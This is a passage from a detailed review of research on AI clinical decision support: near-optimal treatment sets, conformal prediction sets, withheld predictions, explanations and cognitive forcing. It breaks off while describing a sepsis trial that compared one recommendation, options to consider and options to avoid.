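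The best treatment switches from therapy to drugs and back again as depression becomes more severe. This pattern could be real or just noise, since the method treats the estimated values as exact. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by requiring each list to stay within the loss limit under every model in a specified range. Such lists should be safer but shorter, because a treatment that is nearly optimal under one model may not be under another.

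Milani Fard and Pineau tested whether people benefit from such sets with a game in which players clicked through Wikipedia to find pages containing a target word. Some players saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy as hints. For the word "marriage", players with hints found an average of 2.63 pages, compared with 1.94 for players without hints and 1.88 for the computer alone. Hints clearly helped for three of the four words with enough data. But no group saw only the computer's single best hint, so the game doesn't show that a set is better than one suggestion.

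### Near-ties in sepsis treatment

Tang and colleagues applied their algorithm to 20,940 sepsis patients, of whom 2,883 died in hospital. With a 5% tolerance, half of the 750 patient states had more than one near-best action. A program that output only one dose would have left out at least one alternative in each of those states.

Many of the near-ties make clinical sense. For example, the algorithm often grouped similar amounts of fluid together. More surprisingly, it sometimes treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers, who interpreted the results with help from a critical care physician on the team, suggest that some patients are so ill that aggressive treatment and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. The near-tie could also be a mistake caused by learning from doctors' past choices, since doctors usually reserve the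 highest doses for the sickest patients. A doctor who saw "maximum dose" and "no treatment" side by side would need an explanation before trusting either.

Healthier patients had more near-best options than sicker ones, perhaps because the choice of dose matters less when a patient is stable. But the rule itself produces some of this pattern, because a 5% tolerance allows a loss of 4.5 points in a state worth 90 and only 1 point in a state worth 20. The rule also fails when the expected reward is negative. If the best action is worth −50, the cutoff is 95% of that, or −47.5, which even the best action doesn't reach. In those cases the algorithm uses the usual single-best calculation.

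The estimated results of following these policies are hard to believe:

| Policy | Estimated value on test patients |
|---|---|
| What doctors actually did | 73.1 |
| Single best action | 91.6 or 92.2, depending on the method |
| Any action on the 5% list | 84.3 or 89.7, depending on the method |

With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 73 means roughly 14% of patients die, and a value of 92 means about 4% do. That difference would mean preventing more than two-thirds of sepsis deaths, which a better choice of doses is unlikely to do. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that current methods for evaluating a policy from old records are seriously limited, and say they aimed to find reasonable near-ties, not the best treatment for sepsis. But the near-ties come from the same kind of estimates, so doctors should be cautious about them too. A later trial tested how intensive-care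 doctors used such lists.

### Conformal prediction

A different way to build a set is conformal prediction, which doesn't ask whether options are almost equally good. It returns a set of labels, such as diagnoses, that contains the correct one with a chosen probability:

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate that the designer will accept. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure, which works with any model that gives each label a probability:

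1. Set aside *n* cases that the model has not seen and whose correct labels are known. This is the calibration set.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

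Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 90th score, here 0.80, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient whose probabilities are 55% for pneumonia, 25% for a blood clot in the lung and 12% for heart failure gets a set containing pneumonia and the clot. If the model gives pneumonia 93%, the set contains only pneumonia. The size of the set therefore reflects the model's uncertainty.

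If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the correct diagnosis is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large sets.

However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If the set is right for 95% of 900 patients with a common form of a disease, it can be right for only 45% of 100 patients with a rare form and still reach 90% overall. Doctors may need the most help with the rare cases.

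The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. The formula works with as few as nine cases at a 10% error rate, but there is about a 13% chance that the resulting prediction sets will contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it could encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few cases. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a study of skin lesions, used about 500 cases, which would usually keep coverage within 3 percentage points of a 90% target. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can invalidate the guarantee, however large the calibration set is.

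Treatment poses a more basic problem because it often has no single correct label. Several antibiotics could cure the woman with cystitis, and her record shows only what happened with the one she took. A designer could use the doctor's choice as the correct label, but the guarantee would then be that the set usually contains what a doctor would have prescribed. That measures agreement with doctors, as did the Watson results that were so hard to interpret. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues have developed a version for treatments that tries to account for the difference between the best treatment, which nobody observes, and an estimate of it.

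Every treatment in a near-optimal set should be acceptable if the estimates are right, whereas a conformal set of diagnoses contains at most one correct label when the patient has only one disease, and the doctor still has to find it. Like QMR's ranks, a conformal set doesn't show whether one label is far more likely than the next. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that how a person should best use such a set is "underdefined".

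### How people use prediction sets

A system could require people to choose from the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this and found in simulations that it could make experts more accurate. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it with 2,751 people online, who sorted images into 16 categories. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also select "Other" and pick a different category.

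Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose outside it, across all useful error rates. Those who overrode the model often made things worse, as one would expect given that people working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. But requiring people to choose from the set guarantees a mistake whenever the set omits the correct answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) designed a way to limit how often people get an answer wrong that they would have got right alone, and found that reducing this harm also reduced accuracy.

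Hospitals could hardly use the forced version for treatment, because a doctor has to be able to prescribe something else when they know a patient reacted badly to every drug on the list.

Cresswell and colleagues let people answer freely. They randomly assigned 450 participants to one of three tasks and to receive either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. They matched the two kinds of list so that both would contain the correct label about equally often.

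| Task | Average size of conformal set | Model's top guess correct | Advantage of conformal set over top three (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Identifying the emotion in a comment | 2.49 | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in a sentence | 1.82 | 91.1% | 0.7 |

All three advantages were statistically significant, so a list that changes length with the model's uncertainty seems better than one of fixed length. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When the researchers made the conformal sets slightly longer, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

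This is weaker support for lists than it appears. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label and so gave participants a single answer. The experiment also had no group that always saw one answer. On two of the three tasks, the model's top guess was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so always following it would have worked better.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include a single-answer condition. They randomly assigned 600 people to see no predictions, the model's top guess, its top ten guesses or a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 categories. The researchers had corrupted 12 of the images with blur, frost or snow to test what happens when a model is given data unlike its training data.

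| Images | Top guess | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard for the model, smaller sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, about 30 labels in the set | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, about 91 labels in the set | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The single answer did best on easy corrupted images, where the model was usually right, while the sets did best on hard ones. This fits both the objection that extra options dilute a correct answer and the case for showing them when the top answer is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because people who saw the top guess or top ten also saw the model's confidence in each guess, while those who saw conformal sets did not.

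People also missed correct answers they were shown, much as QMR's users did. When people labeled hard normal images incorrectly, the correct label was among the options shown 60% of the time with conformal sets and 80% of the time with the top ten.

### Prediction sets in clinical research

These participants were members of the public looking at photographs and short texts. Clinical studies have mostly tested the sets themselves. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared such sets with the labels several experts gave the same cervical cell images. Three conformal methods reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes. MIT's engineering department similarly reports in *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* that the sets are often "far too large to be useful".

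A standard conformal set also treats all errors alike, although missing a cancer is much worse than missing a harmless mole. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that targets severe errors and checks whether there is enough evidence for each safety claim. The method could certify an overall severe-error rate of 5% for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images. It couldn't certify a rate of 1% in any of its three settings, because there were too few severe cases. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need 299 severe cases without one error for a single claim, and more if it tested several claims at once.

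Doctors also need to know what to do with an ambiguous set. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026) describes a prototype that predicts whether a patient's lung cancer will respond to treatment. If the set contains both "response" and "no response", the paper recommends that the doctor treat the measurements as inconclusive and monitor the patient more closely or order more tests, but not change the treatment on that basis. This advice is sensible, and a doctor with only a single prediction would have no reason to follow it.

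### Giving no answer when unsure

If a large set is hard to use, the software could show no predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for hard corrupted images that need very large sets, because people who saw no predictions were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people who saw the sets. But the people who saw no predictions had never used the AI, and a doctor who normally gets advice might react differently when it is missing.

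In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians. In selective prediction, a system withholds predictions that are likely to be harmful and leaves those decisions to the user. The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, the lung disease COPD, or several of these at once. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

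The results below cover only the conditions for which the system had flagged the prediction as potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong advice removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but left the extra undertreatment about the same. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, so patients could fare worse even though overall accuracy improved.

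They suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice, and only 2 points among those who had. Experience with the software may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

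A real system would probably do worse at choosing what to withhold. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, and also withheld a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. But these were written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might learn to handle the message with practice. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline from 62%. It can't easily explain the difference between the two AI groups, although the researchers tested each group only against the unaided cases, not against the other group.

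The study didn't test showing doctors a set of possible diagnoses in place of the missing prediction, so it can't show which is better. But a list also leaves things out, and doctors may read those omissions as advice too. Tang and colleagues' algorithm considered a dose only if doctors had used it at least five times in similar patients. A doctor therefore couldn't tell from the list whether a dose was missing because it is harmful or because hardly anyone has tried it.

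## Whether reasons help doctors reject bad advice

A stated reason for each missing dose would remove that doubt. Advocates of ranked options expect more from reasons than this. They hope that a doctor who can see why a treatment is at the top will notice when it shouldn't be. Whether that works may depend on the kind of reason, and people use the word for at least three kinds of information:

| Kind of reason | Example for the woman with cystitis | Mistake it could expose |
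|---|---|---|
| Why the model produced this output | "Main factors: age 34, no fever, normal kidneys" | The model used a wrong or irrelevant fact |
| What evidence supports the treatment | "Most effective drug in a trial of 720 women" | The evidence is weak, or the patient is unlike those in the trial |
| Why one option beats another for this patient | "Nitrofurantoin rather than trimethoprim, because over 20% of local *E. coli* resist trimethoprim" | The comparison is false, or omits something the doctor knows |

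Ranked options with rationales are meant to provide the third kind, but Watson for Oncology mainly supplied the second. Experiments with clinicians have mostly tested the first kind, probably because software can generate it automatically.

### Explanations of the model's output

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician decided 5 cases alone and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Eight of the recommendations were good and four were poor. Five experts had already scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and each clinician received the score of the drug they chose.

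The recommendations came with one of four explanations. Some had none. Some had a placebo, a line stating only that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without any recommendation, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With one, they scored as follows:

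| Explanation | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All types together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Good recommendations made no clear difference to the clinicians' choices, while poor ones made them worse. The drop was largest when a poor recommendation came with facts from the patient's history, the only type of explanation for which the drop was clearly more than chance. But the differences between the four types could be chance, so this doesn't prove that such facts are worse than no explanation. Prescribing rules are the closest of the four to a reason for preferring one drug for this patient, and the drop was smallest with them, but each clinician saw them with a poor recommendation only once.

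Below the main recommendation, the screen also showed a ranked list of the model's top five drugs, with the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each one for three months. For poor recommendations, the researchers changed only the top drug, so reasonable alternatives stayed on the screen. These alternatives did not prevent the harm. They may have reduced it, but this is unknown because no group saw the top drug alone. Oddly, experienced prescribers scored below "fair" without help, so either they chose badly or the five experts had unusual standards.

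Clinicians who knew more about machine learning were much less likely to follow the recommendations. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not at all familiar". But the more familiar clinicians were also more confident and scored lower, so scepticism about the software didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

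*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a similar experiment from 2023 with the AI Clinician, the program that suggests doses for sepsis. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients they had no extra information, and for the rest they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the facts that most influenced them.

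| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The doses the AI suggested influenced the doctors, and adding an explanation had no further effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the advice any more closely, so such ratings are a poor way to measure what an explanation does. Several doctors commented that the facts listed in the explanations made little physiological sense. A doctor could take that as a sign that the advice is wrong or that the AI has found a pattern people miss.

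The experiment measured how far doctors moved, without classing any suggestion as wrong. It therefore can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad doses.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Some of the same researchers then tested unsafe advice directly in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw the AI's doses and then chose again. For two of the six patients, the AI's doses were dangerously high or low. The physicians also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

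The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the AI. Both figures for unsafe recommendations are far better than the antidepressant results would suggest.

The explanations probably did little to help physicians reject unsafe advice. The AI's screen showed four: the most important facts, the most influential past cases, the predicted change in the risk of death, and a comparison of the recommended dose with the alternatives. The last is similar to the reasons that would accompany ranked options. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians, and they looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe. But they didn't look at the explanations more, and they didn't go back to the chart or the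 monitor to find out what was wrong. Because every physician had the explanations, the study can't show how they would have done without them.

Two other features of the experiment may explain the high rejection rate. The unsafe doses were extreme, and in a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The doctors in the experiment had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with.

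A doctor who rejects advice may still move towards it. For example, a physician might refuse a tenfold overdose but raise her own dose a little because of it. Festor and colleagues measured this anchoring by the weight of advice, as in the pathology experiment, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations.

Doctors may look at explanations more if they can check them against something. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that verifiable explanations encouraged people to check the image in a chest X-ray experiment where 6 of 24 AI recommendations were wrong. X-rays are well suited to this because the evidence is on the screen, while the basis for preferring one antidepressant to another usually isn't.

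### When a trial and a model disagree

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested what physicians do with conflicting evidence about treatments for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They showed 32 physicians 12 versions of the same patient, a 62-year-old man. The physicians had to choose between two treatments identified only as "red" and "blue".

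They received the information in stages and chose again after each one:

1. The results of a randomised trial, in which red always gave better survival with similar side effects, and whether the patient would have qualified for that trial.
2. A machine-learning model's predictions of survival and side effects for this particular patient.
3. Whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how well the model had performed on outside data.

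The trial and the model were both simulated. In the five versions below, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and no extra side effects from blue.

| Patient qualified for the trial | Model trained on similar patients | Side effects predicted by the model | Physicians who switched to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Similar | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | Similar | 56% |
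| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar | 72% |

Most of the switching happened at the second stage, before the physicians knew anything about the model's quality. Hussain and colleagues showed predicted outcomes instead of a recommended treatment because earlier research had found that recommendations bias doctors more, but the physicians still followed the predictions.

Hussain and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, but following the model was not always a mistake. If the trial excluded patients like this one and the model learned from such patients, the model may well be the better guide. The experiment had no correct answer against which to check the physicians' decisions. Following the model is harder to defend in the first two rows, where the patient qualified for the trial and the physicians had no reason yet to trust the model over the trial.

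The last row is the most worrying, because only 3 of the 32 physicians changed their choice after learning that the model had not been trained on similar patients, although they became less confident. One told the researchers, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Others pointed out that the model had performed well on outside data. That is a better argument, but good average performance is weak evidence that the model works for a kind of patient who was rare in its training data.

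In another version, where the model predicted more side effects with blue, 9 physicians did change their choice after reading the warning. For three versions, the researchers added the result of a check on whether the model could reproduce the trial's findings in a matched group of patients. The physicians rated the model higher when it passed and lower when it failed, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check afterwards.

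These results come from a small, unrepresentative group. Only 11% of the invited physicians took part, and 29 of the 32 were still in training. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. The physicians also could not postpone the decision or ask for more information.

### Accuracy on similar cases

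Hussain and colleagues' warning showed physicians whether the model had seen similar patients, but not how often it had been right about them. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of accuracy information with 272 members of the public. Participants guessed whether 40 people earned more or less than $80,000 a year, in most cases with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. To estimate the model's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups. A participant might then see that the model was right for 82.5% of people similar to the one they were judging.

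The model got eight cases wrong. Its confidence score and its accuracy on similar people were suitably low in four of them and misleadingly high in the other four. The last two columns below show the odds of following a wrong prediction, relative to participants who saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following it when the figures were misleadingly high | Odds of following it when they were suitably low |
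|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.31 (could be chance) | 1.38 (could be chance) |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

The overall accuracy figure didn't clearly improve decisions. This makes sense, because knowing that a model is wrong one time in five doesn't help anyone identify which predictions are wrong. The confidence score and the accuracy on similar people both improved decisions, mainly because participants followed correct predictions more often. The two effects on wrong predictions roughly cancelled out, and neither format significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong predictions overall.

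Some of the same researchers applied these results to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). Its abstract describes accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original data don't support this. When the AI was confidently wrong, participants who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed the prediction more often than those who saw only the prediction. They followed it less often than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance.

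Earlier research was more encouraging. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found, across three tasks and 225 people, that describing how a model performs on particular subgroups helped people correct its failures. A hospital could similarly warn doctors if a program does badly for a particular group, such as patients with kidney failure.

Doing this would be harder for treatments than for incomes, because medical records don't show which treatment would have been best. The participants guessing incomes also learned the right answer after every guess, which let them find out how far to trust the figures, but doctors rarely get such feedback.

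### Making users think first

All of these designs depend on people using the information they are shown. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of the AI and stop evaluating each explanation. They tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, intuitive decisions to make people think. Doctors already use versions of this, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

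In the experiment, 199 members of the public looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI ranked four replacements and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrate and how similar it would taste, so its output was a ranked list with reasons. Some participants saw this list immediately, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. The others were given one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

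| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

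The reasons themselves didn't help because they only explained why one option was better than another, and the AI made its mistakes before it drew up the options. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then listed good replacements for a different one. The figures beside each replacement could be accurate but irrelevant. The medical equivalent is a well-argued list of antibiotics for a patient who doesn't have an infection.

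Forcing also has a cost when the AI is right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing barely changed accuracy overall, so people must have done slightly worse on the rest. The table implies that they found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice immediately, and 67% with forcing. On those figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time:

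0.19 × share wrong > 0.05 × share right

This estimate is rough, since the 5-point loss could be due to chance. A hospital might also accept more small errors in exchange for fewer dangerous ones. But the estimate suggests that forcing is most useful where the software is unreliable or its mistakes are especially harmful.

Forcing designs also take more time and effort to use. If a doctor writes 40 prescriptions a day, a 30-second wait for each adds 20 minutes. Participants found these designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software by asking doctors which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can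 also make people perform worse.

The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole task right, including choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it. Among those who don't, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Comparing the options

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another, which is the kind of reasoning that ranked options are meant to provide. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such explanations for a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Their system predicted which exercise a typical person would pick, compared it with the AI's choice, and explained only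 the differences. For a character who wanted to lose weight, for example, it might explain that running is better than pilates because running is cardio.

The experiment had 628 participants from the general public. Those who saw contrastive explanations later did better without the AI than those who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Requiring participants to choose an exercise before seeing the comparison made no significant difference to accuracy or learning. But those who didn't have to choose first felt more competent and in control, so a comparison may avoid some of the annoyance of cognitive forcing.

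Learning is a benefit, since a doctor who understands a treatment better should be better able to question a program later, but it isn't the same as rejecting wrong advice now. When this AI was wrong, the explanation compared one wrong exercise with another, and a bad option can look good beside a worse one. For medicine, the researchers suggest comparing the AI's choice with the one a guideline recommends. That would better protect doctors from wrong advice, as long as the guideline suits the patient.

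*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more radical approach called "evaluative AI", which rules out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against the rest instead of arguing for one. The user decides which options to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. For a suspicious patch of skin, an evaluative program might list melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with the findings that support and contradict each.

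*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared showing people evidence for and against each possibility with giving them a recommendation and an explanation. People who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and agreed with the model less often when it was wrong, but they also disagreed with it slightly more often when it was right. This is the best evidence here that the content of a reason can help people reject wrong advice, although the format also left out the recommendation, which may explain much of the effect.

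### Better rejection or more confidence

Explanations of what drove the model's advice have the weakest record with clinicians. They didn't help prescribers reject poor antidepressant recommendations, and they didn't change how closely intensive-care doctors followed the AI. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that they sometimes help members of the public. The benefit probably depends on whether checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem unaided.

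Evidence for a treatment can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. In the myeloma study, physicians became more confident when the model agreed with the trial, even for a patient whom neither the model nor the trial represented well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a preliminary result that people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when they also saw the predicted outcome.

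Cognitive forcing, which changes the timing of the reasons but not their content, has the clearest effect on whether people reject wrong advice. The studies of cognitive forcing and contrastive explanations tested members of the public on simple tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that such participants may not behave like the professionals who would use a real system. A third of the studies it covers used a simulated AI.

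Researchers have therefore not yet run the most relevant test of ranked options, which would give doctors a tiered list with a bad treatment in the preferred tier and show comparative reasons to only half of the doctors. The prescribing rules in the antidepressant study are the nearest equivalent. Clinicians who saw them with a poor recommendation scored 0.029 higher than those who saw no explanation. If that difference is real, confirming it would take roughly 11 times as many responses as Jacobs and colleagues collected.

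## The sepsis trial: one recommendation, several options or options to avoid

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial that compared three formats for treatment advice. The 228 US critical care physicians in the trial received either one recommended treatment, a short list of options to consider, or a short list of options to avoid. An expert panel judged their decisions.

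The physicians had to decide how to manage a sepsis patient's fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. One patient is 87 and has pneumonia and a new irregular heart rhythm. Her blood pressure has fallen to 84/45, and she needs pure oxygen through a mask. Intravenous fluid might raise her blood pressure but could collect in her lungs and leave her needing a ventilator. A vasopressor could also raise her blood pressure but might worsen her heart rhythm. Her doctors have been giving her a diuretic, which removes fluid. Continuing it might help her lungs but lower her blood pressure further.

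### How the model ranked twelve plans

The AI model chose from twelve plans. Each combined one of four fluid decisions (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with one of three vasopressor decisions (none, one or several). It ranked them in five steps:

1. Convert the patient's record, including vital signs, test results and earlier treatments, into a set of numbers that is similar for patients in a similar condition.
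2. Find the 100 most similar cases among past patients who were about equally ill.
3. Group those cases by the plan that doctors chose.
4. Calculate the share of each group that died in hospital.
5. Recommend the plan with the lowest death rate.

This method is easy to explain, but it can produce very small groups. Suppose 60 of the 100 similar patients received plan A and 12 of them died, while 10 received plan B and one died. The model would rank plan B higher because its death rate was 10%, compared with 20% for plan A. One more death in the smaller group would have made the two rates equal.

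The patients in each group may also differ in ways that the model doesn't capture. Doctors stop fluids and vasopressors when a patient is recovering, so stopping both can look like the safest plan even if it would be dangerous for someone who still needs support. The model's output seems to reflect this error. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had already shown the model's output to doctors, many of whom disagreed when it favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors to two patients with low blood pressure.

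### Better overall, weaker in complex cases

Before the trial, the researchers tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. They couldn't observe what would have happened if doctors had followed its recommendations, so they estimated it with weighted importance sampling. This method gives more weight to past patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendations. Survival scored 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ function.

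| Patients | Number | Model's estimated advantage over doctors (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Plausible plans very different from each other | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Four or more plausible plans | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

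Overall, the model's policy scored significantly better than the doctors' decisions. Its advantage was significantly smaller for patients whose plausible plans differed widely, and for those with many abnormal results, than for other patients. In both groups its estimated score was lower than the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance. Its advantage was also smaller for patients with four or more plausible plans, though that reduction could be due to chance too. Severe organ failure made almost no difference to the advantage. The model therefore seems to have done less well when patients were complicated, not simply when they were very sick.

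The overall advantage is suspiciously large. Survival and death are scored 30 points apart, so if the 2.97 points came entirely from survival, they would represent roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Yet the model agreed with the doctors on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes the same problem with earlier sepsis models, which appear to reduce deaths in old records but often make recommendations that clinicians consider spurious.

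### Three formats and six difficult patients

The trial used six cases based on real patients, chosen because they were complex. Besides Esther, they included a man with heart failure whose oxygen needs were rising after three litres of fluid, and a woman with cirrhosis whose kidneys had stopped producing urine. Each physician decided four cases and could then do two more. They saw the AI's advice in all but one case, which was used for comparison.

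The researchers assigned each physician at random to one format:

- **Recommended treatment:** the one plan with the lowest predicted risk of death.
- **Options to consider:** the two or three plans with the lowest predicted risk, always including the one in the recommended-treatment format.
- **Options to avoid:** the one to three plans with the highest predicted risk.

The researchers expected the lists to protect physicians from bad advice. A longer list is more likely to contain something useful, and physicians who have to choose for themselves might think harder.

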